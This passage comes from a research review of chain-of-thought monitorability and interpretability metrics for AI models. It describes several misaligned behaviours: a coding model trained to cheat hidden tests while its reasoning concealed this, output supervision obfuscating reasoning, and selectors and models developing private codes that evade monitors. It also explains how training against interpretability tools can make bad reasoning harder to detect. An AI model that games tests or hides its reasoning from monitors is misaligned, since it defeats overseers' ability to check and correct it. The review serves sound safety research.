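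Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI also got more information by asking a follow-up question after the answer, such as whether the model had used a hint, and letting the monitor read the new reasoning. This helped most when the original reasoning was short, and helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply without its reasoning. Follow-up questions improve monitorability without retraining the model, and they use extra computation only for the answers somebody wants to investigate.

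### A smaller model that thinks for longer

A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning in its activations and less in the text. To test whether this makes larger models harder to monitor, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by up to a factor of about 100. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, varied how long each one reasoned, and compared their monitorability at equal test scores.

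OpenAI found that a small model reasoning for a long time could match a large model reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, but the small model used more computation to produce its answers. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax, and uses the same term for the performance lost by not giving that computation to the large model.

Suppose a large model scores 60% using one unit of computation per question, and a smaller model needs three units to reach the same score. If the large model would score 63% with three units, a developer who chooses the smaller model either uses two extra units per question for the same score or scores three points lower at equal computation. OpenAI found a small loss in performance at equal computation and a large gain in monitorability.

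This is some of the most direct evidence of a trade-off in reasoning text, because it compares models across a range of performance levels. But the team trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one clearly didn't fit the pattern of the others, so differences between training runs may have affected the results. The test questions were also similar to the training tasks. The comparison leaves out waiting time, which could matter to users if a small model must write many more tokens.

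### When reinforcement learning helps

Reinforcement learning could make reasoning less informative, for instance by rewarding shorter text. OpenAI tracked two of its large training runs and found that monitorability rose early and then changed little. It cautions that two runs are weak evidence about much larger ones.

Xiong and colleagues examined this early rise in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They trained the models on mathematics, code, science or instruction following (tasks whose answers must meet stated conditions), and on mixtures of these. The reward depended only on correctness and format. They measured monitorability mostly by adding hints to questions and scoring a monitor with g-mean². The table shows the average change for both models on science, code and general questions.

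| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from the first 300 steps, and random variation alone would make the best of several results look like an improvement. But this affects every row, so it doesn't easily explain why the type of data mattered so much. Training on science even made Qwen3-4B less monitorable on code.

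Adding instruction-following data afterwards also seemed to help. Models already trained on the other three kinds of data trained on it for another 600 steps. Qwen3-4B's peak score was 0.639 with this data and 0.542 without it, and the smaller model's was 0.566 with it and 0.420 without it. The models given instruction-following data trained for 1,200 steps in total and the others for 800, so the extra training may explain part of the difference.

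Performance and monitorability were positively correlated for some kinds of test question and negatively correlated for others, and the pattern differed between the two models. Training only on instruction following made the smaller model easy to monitor but substantially worse at its tasks. These results count against the idea that improving performance automatically improves monitorability, and also against a fixed trade-off between them.

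Xiong and colleagues did find a trade-off when they changed how long the smaller model could reason during training on mathematics. Training with a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 4,096 slightly improved its performance but lowered its average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29, not far above the 0.25 that random flagging can reach. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, because OpenAI compared reasoning lengths in finished models, while this experiment changed the limit during training.

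Models' reasoning was also harder to monitor on difficult questions, although these should require more written steps. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model may use the hint without clearly saying so when a problem is beyond its ability. The argument that reasoning text is informative when a model needs it to reach the answer therefore works best for problems the model can solve only by writing out steps.

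The monitorability measure may also be misleading. Models with higher monitorability attended more to the question but tended to attend less to their reasoning when answering. Since the hints are in the question, a model could score well without relying much on what it wrote. To check this, the team changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and recorded whether the answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, the results agreed well with the monitorability scores on most tasks. For the smaller model, they agreed on mathematics but less consistently on other tasks.

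### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

Rewarding reasoning for looking good can make it less informative. OpenAI describes the chain of thought in its reasoning models as a private space whose content training doesn't penalize. This fits its earlier proposal, from 2025, to keep reasoning monitorable by using graders that judge only the final output.

This practice conflicts with the original prover-verifier game, which rewards the reasoning text for convincing a verifier. Kirchner and colleagues recognised that this reward might limit performance and encourage a model to hide its intentions, which was another reason they favoured a separate translator. With a translator, developers can train the text that users read and leave the solver's reasoning alone.

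*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) reports that training can make reasoning less informative even when graders see only the outputs. The paper introduces two mitigations that improved the balance of monitorability and task performance compared with regular training. It describes this as a Pareto improvement, which means regular training wasn't on the Pareto front in these experiments.

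### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Anwar and colleagues propose a separate stage of training that makes reasoning more informative without asking a monitor to judge it. For each prompt x, the model writes n pairs of reasoning z and output o. The reward for pair i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the other reasoning texts for the same prompt. Suppose there are two pairs, and the first has a one-token output. If that output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If its probability is 0.8 after both, the reward is 0, because the reasoning reveals nothing about which output will follow. On average, the bracketed part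 estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

A model could earn this reward by giving its text a meaning that only it can use. To discourage this, the method limits how far the model's outputs can drift from the original model's when both are given the same reasoning. It enforces the limit with an adjustable multiplier, as the constrained methods for training on two objectives do. It also concentrates on the least informative reasoning, so that a model can't improve its average by adding detail where the text is already clear.

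The team first tested whether their method could repair reasoning that had become too short. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason in fewer tokens, then applied the method. Another language model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and for legibility, and the monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings. The table shows average scores before and after 200 steps of shortening, and the effect of the repair with the looser of two limits.

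| Test | Original | Shortened | Share of loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

A simple compromise is to use the original model for some questions and the one with shortened reasoning for the rest. Keeping 80% of the reduction in reasoning length that way would recover roughly 20% of the lost monitorability. The method did much better than this on science and general knowledge. On mathematics it recovered slightly less than the roughly 27.5% expected from a simple mixture that kept 72.5% of the reduction. Task performance on MMLU-Pro and AIME stayed the same or improved, so the main drawback was longer reasoning. Shortening had also reduced monitorability only slightly, by at most about 0.3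 points on a four-point scale.

In a second experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a coding model that they had deliberately trained to cheat. It usually passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones, and its reasoning didn't reveal this. After the new training, the share of programs that passed the hidden tests rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. A monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating, up from 1.4%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Performance and monitorability improved together largely because the model went back to writing reasoning that it could already turn into correct code, so a model that starts out working well has less to gain this way.

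The method also helped with undamaged models. On three sets of harmful requests, it made two monitors better at using part of a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning to predict whether its response would be safe. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points.

It is less clear that the reasoning also became more important to the answer. To test this, the team looked for passages that changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. With the looser limit, 45.5% of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning texts on GPQA-Diamond contained such a passage, up from 41.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. The average text grew from about 71 sentences to 115.

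## How explainability is measured

Explainability has no single measure equivalent to prediction loss. Some researchers intervene on a model and check whether an explanation predicted the effect. Others measure the explanation's length or how much of the model's behaviour it accounts for, or test whether people or other models can use it. A model can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another, so the choice of measure can determine whether explainability seems to reduce performance.

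### Five conditions for an explanation

Madsen and colleagues list five conditions that the explanations of an interpretable model should meet:

- Nativeness: the things the explanation refers to, such as concepts, are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts how the output changes when someone intervenes on those things.
- Validity: training prepared the model for these interventions.
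- Interpretation: the names and descriptions that people read are accurate.
- Coverage: the explanation accounts for at least a stated share of the prediction and reports the rest as unexplained.

They call nativeness, agreement and validity "causal faithfulness" because these conditions concern the model's computation. They call interpretation and coverage "semantic faithfulness", which concerns whether the explanation means something useful to a person.

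A model meets these conditions only for a particular kind of explanation and a particular set of interventions. In Steerling-8B, removing a concept's contribution just before the output layer changes a logit by exactly the stated amount. But adding the concept's direction in an earlier layer has an effect that passes through all the remaining layers, and the stated contributions don't predict the result. A claim that explanations are faithful should therefore specify which interventions it covers.

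### Removing words and concepts

Many explanations highlight the words in the input that supposedly mattered most. Madsen and colleagues mention two tests for such explanations, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which they trace to work by DeYoung and colleagues from 2020. If x is the input, r the highlighted words and y the model's output, the usual definitions are

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

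sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r alone)

Suppose a model gives a film review a 90% probability of being negative, and the explanation highlights "dull" and "overlong". If the probability falls to 30% without these words, comprehensiveness is 0.6. If the probability is still 85% when only these words remain, sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero. Highlighting the whole review would give a sufficiency of zero, so a fair comparison needs explanations that highlight the same number of words.

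Removing the highlighted words together matters because words can substitute for each other. If a review contains both "dull" and "boring", removing only one may barely change the prediction, while removing both changes it a lot. A test that removed one word at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

Both tests may fail the validity condition. Few reviews in the training data consist of the words "dull overlong", so the model's response may reflect how it handles strange input more than the effect of those two words. Steerling-8B has an advantage here because it was trained on text with hidden tokens. Models trained only to predict the next token usually have no learned equivalent of a blank.

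Agreement is a stricter test because the explanation has to predict the size of the effect:

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Here Δℓ is the observed change in the output's logit, Δ̂ℓ is the change predicted from the explanation alone, and ξ is the tolerance. An explanation that predicts a drop of 1.5 when the logit drops by 1.3 passes with a tolerance of 0.25 and fails with a tolerance of 0.1. Gradient-based explanations can easily fail this test because a gradient measures the response to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word, and removing the word is a large change.

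### A correct number under a misleading name

An explanation can pass the agreement test perfectly and still mislead its reader. For example, the leaky "sport" concept from the discussion of concept bottlenecks has an activation of 0.8 in passages about men's sport and 0.9 in passages about women's sport. Suppose the model is choosing between "he" and "she", the concept adds 10 times its activation to the logit of "she", and the rest of the model favours "he" by 8.5.

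| | Men's sport | Women's sport |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of "sport" to "she" | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Lead of "she" over "he" | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lead after removing "sport" | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| Observed change | −8.0 | −9.0 |

The observed changes match the stated contributions exactly, so the error is zero in both cases. Yet the concept's small difference in activation determines which pronoun the model ranks higher. To predict the pronoun in a new passage, a reader would have to guess the activation from the name "sport", and would have no reason to expect different values for men and women.

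Agreement would still be perfect if someone changed the concept's name to "tax law", because the formula doesn't contain any names. Testing an interpretation therefore requires evidence about what the concept responds to.

### Coverage and size

Steerling-8B's coverage measure is the share of a logit that comes from its concepts. For sparse autoencoders, researchers often use explained variance:

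explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

where x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction and E is an average over the data. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

Another measure is loss recovered, one of eight that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use to compare autoencoders:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

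H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace them. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10 nats, the score is (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2.0) = 7.6/8, or 95%. Despite this high score, the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.4 nats, about 40 times the typical loss gap between the softmax linear unit models and ordinary ones. The score is high mainly because replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss so much more.

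An autoencoder can also have high coverage but miss most of the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of features and level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%.

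They recovered almost only the most common features, since a feature that is rarely active contributes little to the average error. Even when all the features were equally common, the same three types recovered almost none of them, while explaining about 67% of the variance. The fourth type, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. The artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike those in language, so these percentages may not hold for real models.

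The size of an explanation is easier to measure, for example by counting the connections in a circuit or the features active on each token. Shorter explanations take less time to read, but an autoencoder limited to fewer active features usually reconstructs the activations less accurately. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time. Each feature would then stand for one possible state of the network, so nobody would learn anything from it.

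The five conditions don't limit how long an explanation can be. One that listed the contributions of all of Steerling-8B's roughly 135,000 named and unnamed concepts could meet all five and still be too long to read.

### Tests with people and with language models

The most direct test of understanding is whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do. One group sees explanations and then predicts the model's outputs on new inputs, while another group makes the same predictions without explanations:

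gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without

If the groups are right 70% and 60% of the time, the gain is 10 percentage points. The test needs the second group because people can often guess an output from the input alone. Even a large gain doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights showed. The Guide Labs study of concept names was narrower than this test because its participants didn't predict any of Steerling-8B's outputs.

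People can't check tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers often use language models instead. One model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description, such as "measurements and quantities". A model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), describes three versions of this test:

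- In simulation, the model predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- In detection, it picks out the passages in which the feature is active.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.

Korznikov and colleagues' version of detection uses 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. If the model classifies 90 of the 100 correctly, the feature scores 0.90. These scores measure how well a description fits the inputs that activate a feature, and a feature can have a perfect description without affecting the output. Monitorability scores also rely on a model's predictions, but of behaviour instead of activations.

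The table matches each kind of measure to the conditions it tests.

| Measure | Conditions it tests | How a good score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Agreement, roughly | The model may be reacting to unfamiliar input |
| Predicted against observed effect | Nativeness and agreement | The names may be wrong |
| Explained variance and loss recovered | Coverage | Most of the rare features may be missing |
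| Number of connections or active features | None | A short explanation may be false |
| People's predictions of outputs | Interpretation, and partly coverage | People may use cues that the model ignores |
| Automated scores for descriptions | Interpretation | The feature may not affect the output |

No measure in the table tests validity. Researchers have to check it separately, by comparing the interventions with what the model met in training.

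### Scores for networks that have learned nothing

If a score measures what a network has learned, it should be much lower for a network with random weights. Heap and colleagues tested this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained models, on the same models before any training, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. As a control, they gave each token in the trained models a new random list of numbers every time it occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

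In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained networks had a clearer advantage in the smallest models. An earlier study of one-layer transformers also found that automated scores distinguished trained networks from random ones, so the scores may distinguish them less well in larger networks.

A likely reason is that the text already has structure that a random network preserves. Such a network still gives the word "coffee" a fairly consistent representation, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "coffee", and a language model can describe that feature accurately. But the description gives no information about what the network has learned. The preserved structure would also explain the low scores for the control, where words had no consistent representation.

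Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random networks features in every layer tended to respond to only one or a few. The autoencoders had therefore found something different in the trained networks, but the difference didn't show up in the average automated scores. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

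Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and made part of the autoencoder random. In one baseline, they fixed each feature's direction at random, so the autoencoder could learn only when to activate it. In another, they fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature and let the autoencoder learn the directions. The table shows results for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. The rows come from different autoencoder types and sparsity levels, so scores are comparable only within a row.

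| Measure | Fully trained | Random directions | Random activation patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

In the second measure, sparse probing, researchers choose the feature most closely associated with a concept, such as positive sentiment, and try to detect the concept from that feature alone. Guessing would score 0.50. The third measure, RAVEL, tests whether changing features can alter one fact without affecting others. An ideal edit would make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

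Random directions matched the trained autoencoder on sparse probing. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because, among tens of thousands of features, at least one will match almost any concept by chance. These random baselines did clearly worse on explained variance and causal editing.

The paper's headline result, that random baselines match trained autoencoders on all the usual measures, relies mostly on a third baseline. This baseline scored 0.79 on explained variance and 0.88 on automated description, compared with 0.85 and 0.90 for the fully trained versions. It also scored up to 0.78 on causal editing. But it is only partly random, because its directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity with their starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point. Two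 random directions in this model typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the baseline can learn a lot.

The evidence against the usual scores is strong for sparse probing and for automated descriptions in large networks, but weaker for causal editing. For all three, the margin over a random baseline is more informative than the raw score. For example, a causal editing score of 0.73 is less impressive when random directions can score about 0.6.

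### One comparison, several rankings

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types, mainly to compare them on Gemma 2. Besides loss recovered, automated descriptions, sparse probing and causal editing, they used four other measures:

- Absorption occurs when a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. A feature for words beginning with S might respond to 95% of them and miss the rest.
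- Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few features stops a classifier of people's professions from relying on gender.
- Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting the features for one category leaves classifiers for other categories unharmed.
- Unlearning tests whether suppressing features related to biology lowers a model's score on biology questions but not on other subjects.

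The rankings often differed from one measure to another. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns features at several levels of detail, did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity, but two other types beat it on loss recovered. The oldest type was worst on loss recovered but best at sparse probing when it could use more than 200 features at a time.

The measures also gave conflicting results about how to design an autoencoder. The table shows two design changes that each lowered the language model's loss when it ran on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations.

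| Change | Explainability measures that improved | Explainability measures that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| A larger dictionary | Automated descriptions | Absorption and, for most types, spurious correlation removal |
| More features active at once | Causal editing, targeted probe perturbation, absorption | Human readability, in many cases |

Enlarging the dictionary improved both performance and the scores for automated descriptions, but it made absorption worse. Whether the same autoencoders show a trade-off between performance and explainability therefore depends on which measure is used. The language model stayed fixed, so these results concern only the performance lost by inserting an explanation into a finished model. Training a model to be explainable could produce a different pattern.

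Some scores also depend on how well the language model represents the concepts being tested. Matryoshka's advantage in removing spurious correlations disappeared in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. If such a score rises with model size, this may therefore be partly because larger models represent the test concepts better.

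They advise against combining the measures into a single score, because the weights would be arbitrary and could hide important trade-offs. A developer who treats explainability as one objective has to choose such weights or use one measure and ignore the others.

### People's understanding of vision models

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured explainability with people instead of language models. They used autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled images, and four were foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from images alone or from images with text. The team collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed the roughly 13,400 that came from the 377 participants who passed its quality checks.

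For each feature, participants saw an artificial image that strongly activates it and nine natural images, with heatmaps of where the feature was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The team scored the descriptions by how well they matched the images and how well they agreed with one another.

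Colin and colleagues were careful about the chance level because an earlier test had got it wrong. In that test, people chose which of two images activates a feature, so guessing should have given 50%. When the team replaced the helpful example images with largely uninformative ones, people still scored 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for another, probably by ruling out the less likely image. With the helpful images, the scores had been 83% and 80%. The first model is therefore 23 points above its baseline and the second about 26, which reverses their ranking.

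The new test fixes the level of chance separately for each image. Let p be the share of the heatmap at or below the value where the person clicked, and let p₀ be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 · p / p₀ if p < p₀

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀) otherwise

If p₀ is 0.7 and someone clicks on a point with p = 0.94, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.3, or 0.9. A click on an average point always scores 0.5. The table gives each model's median click score, multiplied by 100.

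| Model | Training | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

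All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of the same size trained on labelled images, on both tests of understanding. People were most confident about DINOv2, even though it had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement, so people's confidence that they understand a model is a poor substitute for testing their understanding.

Colin and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between explainability and performance on three visual tasks, and they report the two as uncorrelated. But they tested only six models, and with so few, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to reach significance. For classifying images and dividing them into regions, all six correlations were negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77. Correlations were near zero only for the third task, working out which parts of an image belong to the same object. The results are compatible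 with either no relationship or a substantial trade-off.

Explainability correlated more strongly with how local a feature was, meaning how far its activity was confined to a small part of the image (correlations of 0.82 to 0.99). DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, was much easier to understand than DINOv2 and is also among the most capable of the six models. This suggests that explainability and performance can be compatible, although DINOv2 and DINOv3 also differ in other ways.

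The study is weak evidence about whether explainable language models perform worse. It mainly compares models that learned from labels with models that didn't, whereas nearly all language models start by learning to predict text. Participants judged individual features from the end of each network rather than predicting the models' outputs. The lessons about chance levels and confidence apply more readily to language models, because they concern how people respond to tests.

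Locality may be a less useful guide in language. A feature that responds to a single word is as local as possible and easy to name, but Heap and colleagues found many such features in untrained networks.

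## What happens when the explainability score is trained on

To train for explainability, a developer has to include one of these measures, or something close to it, in the training objective. A measure that works well for judging finished models may then stop working, because training raises the score in whatever way is easiest, which may not make the model easier to understand.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which people usually state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a central bank relies on it to control the economy.

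### How a score and its purpose come apart

Suppose a developer rewards a network for having features that a language model can describe accurately. The developer hopes that people will then get better at predicting the network's outputs. At each step, training can make one of two changes:

- It can untangle a feature that mixes several meanings. This raises the description score and helps people by the same amount, but the gains shrink from 4 points to 3, then 2, then half a point.
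- It can replace a broad feature with one that responds to a single word. Such a feature is easier to describe, so the score rises by 1 point, but it explains less, so people's accuracy falls by 1 point.

Training always makes the change that raises the description score most.

| Step | Change | Description score | Outputs people predict correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 60 | 50% |
| 1 | Untangles a feature | 64 | 54% |
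| 2 | Untangles a feature | 67 | 57% |
| 3 | Untangles a feature | 69 | 59% |
| 4 | Adds a single-word feature | 70 | 58% |
| 5 | Adds a single-word feature | 71 | 57% |
| 6 | Adds a single-word feature | 72 | 56% |

The two columns rise together for the first three steps, so a developer who tested the score on those networks would find a perfect correlation. From the fourth step, the description score keeps rising while the other column falls, so the problem is visible only in the other column.

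### Sparse features that miss cases

Sparse autoencoders give a real example. Their training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity:

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here a is the language model's list of activations, â is the reconstruction, fᵢ is the strength of feature i and λ sets the size of the penalty. Sparsity is a proxy for explainability, since people find a few active features easier to read than many.

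*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that this penalty makes features unreliable when one concept includes another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", at right angles and each of length 1, so that the word produces p + c. A readable autoencoder would activate both features at strength 1 and incur a penalty of 2λ. An autoencoder with a single feature along p + c would activate it at strength 1.41 and incur a penalty of only 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the word perfectly, so training favours the single feature. The "starts with S" feature then does not activate on "short", a failure called absorption, which *SAEBench* measures.

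To isolate the cause, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all four. The team then made one rare feature occur only alongside the most common one. The autoencoder's version of the common feature did not activate when the rare one was present, while the other two features were unaffected.

They found the same thing in Gemma 2. One feature seemed to detect tokens starting with S and did so fairly well, but it missed "short", which the model can spell. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. It pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction but was about five times as strong as the usual feature, so it contributed a similar amount. Deleting it greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter. When the team first removed the part pointing in the "starts with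 S" direction, deleting the rest had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Changing the size or sparsity didn't solve it. Very sparse autoencoders tended to have features that were usually right when active but missed many cases, while features in less sparse ones caught more cases but were wrong more often. Someone using a feature to watch for bias or deception could overlook the missed cases, because they would see only the examples that activate it, which would all look right.

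Later remedies change the objective. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains nested groups of features, each of which has to reconstruct the activations without the features outside it:

L = Σⱼ βⱼ ‖a − â⁽ʲ⁾‖²

where â⁽ʲ⁾ uses only the features in group j and βⱼ is the group's weight. If the smallest group contains "starts with S" but not "short", staying silent on "short" makes that group's reconstruction worse. On artificial data, this autoencoder recovered the true features and an ordinary one did not.

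But according to *Feature Hedging* (2025), the new objective introduces a different fault. The small groups lack room for all the features, so they blend ones that tend to occur together. Because a high weight on the small groups causes blending and a low one causes absorption, the paper also tested an intermediate weight, which did better than both the standard Matryoshka design and an ordinary autoencoder on three measures. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports less absorption with another design at several levels of sparsity.

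The penalty can still keep specific features from activating in a Matryoshka autoencoder. *HiPACE* (2026) considers one that has already learned the general feature, where each specific feature adds a component of length α. Activating the specific feature lowers the squared error by α² but adds a penalty of λ, so it reduces the total loss only if λ is below α². With α = 0.3, any penalty above 0.09 keeps the specific feature inactive. The argument depends on the smallest group having learned the general feature, which *HiPACE* assumes but doesn't prove.

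In all these cases the language model stays fixed, so the penalty affects only the tool that people use to interpret it. If a developer trained the language model on such a score, the penalty could also change the computation that the tool is meant to describe.

### Selected words that carry a code

Lei and colleagues (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a classifier that justifies each answer with words from the input. A selector reads the whole text and picks some of the words, and a predictor sees only those. The selected words have to be few and sufficient for nearly the same prediction as the full text. In simplified form, training minimises

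−log p(y | selected words) + k · (number of selected words)

where y is the correct answer and k sets the price of each word. Nobody tells the selector which words are relevant. As *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes, the two parts usually learn cooperatively.

This cooperation lets them develop a code. Suppose the selector picks a comma from every positive film review and a full stop from every negative one. The predictor learns that a comma means "positive" and answers correctly every time. The selection gets an excellent score because it is sufficient and as short as possible, but it doesn't show a reader why a review counts as negative, because the selector now makes the decision and its computation is hidden.

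One remedy, proposed by Yu and colleagues in 2019, is to add a third network. According to *Rationalization through Concepts* (2021), this network tries to predict the answer from the words the selector left out, and the selector is trained to make those predictions less accurate. In the film example, the leftover words still include "dull" and "overlong", so the third network predicts well and the selector is penalized. To reduce the penalty, the selector has to pick the words that contain the evidence.

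Concept leakage has a similar cause, since the parts of the model also train together for accuracy. When Anwar and colleagues reward informative reasoning, they limit how far the model can drift from the original because it might otherwise develop a private code.

### Penalties that improved the model

Training on explanations doesn't always backfire. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised a classifier for being sensitive to inputs that an expert had marked as irrelevant. A simplified version of their objective is

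L + λ Σ (Aᵢ · ∂ log p / ∂xᵢ)²

where Aᵢ is 1 if the expert marked input i as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much a small change in that input affects the prediction.

Suppose a classifier diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, and the hospital with the sickest patients prints a mark in the corner of its images. One version of the classifier uses the lungs and another uses the mark, and both are 95% accurate on the training data. Ordinary training doesn't favor either version, but the penalty raises the loss of the one that uses the mark. At a new hospital that prints marks at random, the version that uses the mark would be right only about half the time if half the patients had pneumonia, while the version that uses the lungs could stay near 95%.

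Ross and colleagues report results of this kind on several data sets. Their models generalised much better when test conditions differed from training, and the explanations were faithful. They also used the penalty, without an expert's guidance, to produce several classifiers that rely on different inputs, for a person to choose from.

In 2020, Plumb and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that made them easier to approximate with a simple linear model near each input. The explanations improved, and accuracy sometimes did too. The linear model's better fit was partly guaranteed because the penalty directly rewarded it. The explanations were also more useful to people in a user study, which is stronger evidence because training didn't optimise for people's responses.

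These penalties probably worked because the classifier had another good way to fit the data. If the mark had been the only useful input, ignoring it would have lowered accuracy, and training would have strongly favored ways to satisfy the penalty while still using the mark. The older results come from models much simpler than today's language models, but this point is central to the current dispute.

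### The dispute over training on internals

Some researchers want to use a language model's activations to train it, for example by rewarding it when a probe detects honesty. Critics object that the probe would then no longer be a reliable check on the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly removes such thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect. In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the Most Forbidden Technique". He thinks developers should train only on the final output and use the tools only to detect misbehaviour.

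*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) agrees with both about language models but defends an exception. Byrnes's example is compassion. People feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system apparently responds to beliefs. He thinks this can work because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, and the reward doesn't directly change the beliefs it responds to. Language models have no such separation. Byrnes also accepts that a brain-like design could fail in less direct ways.

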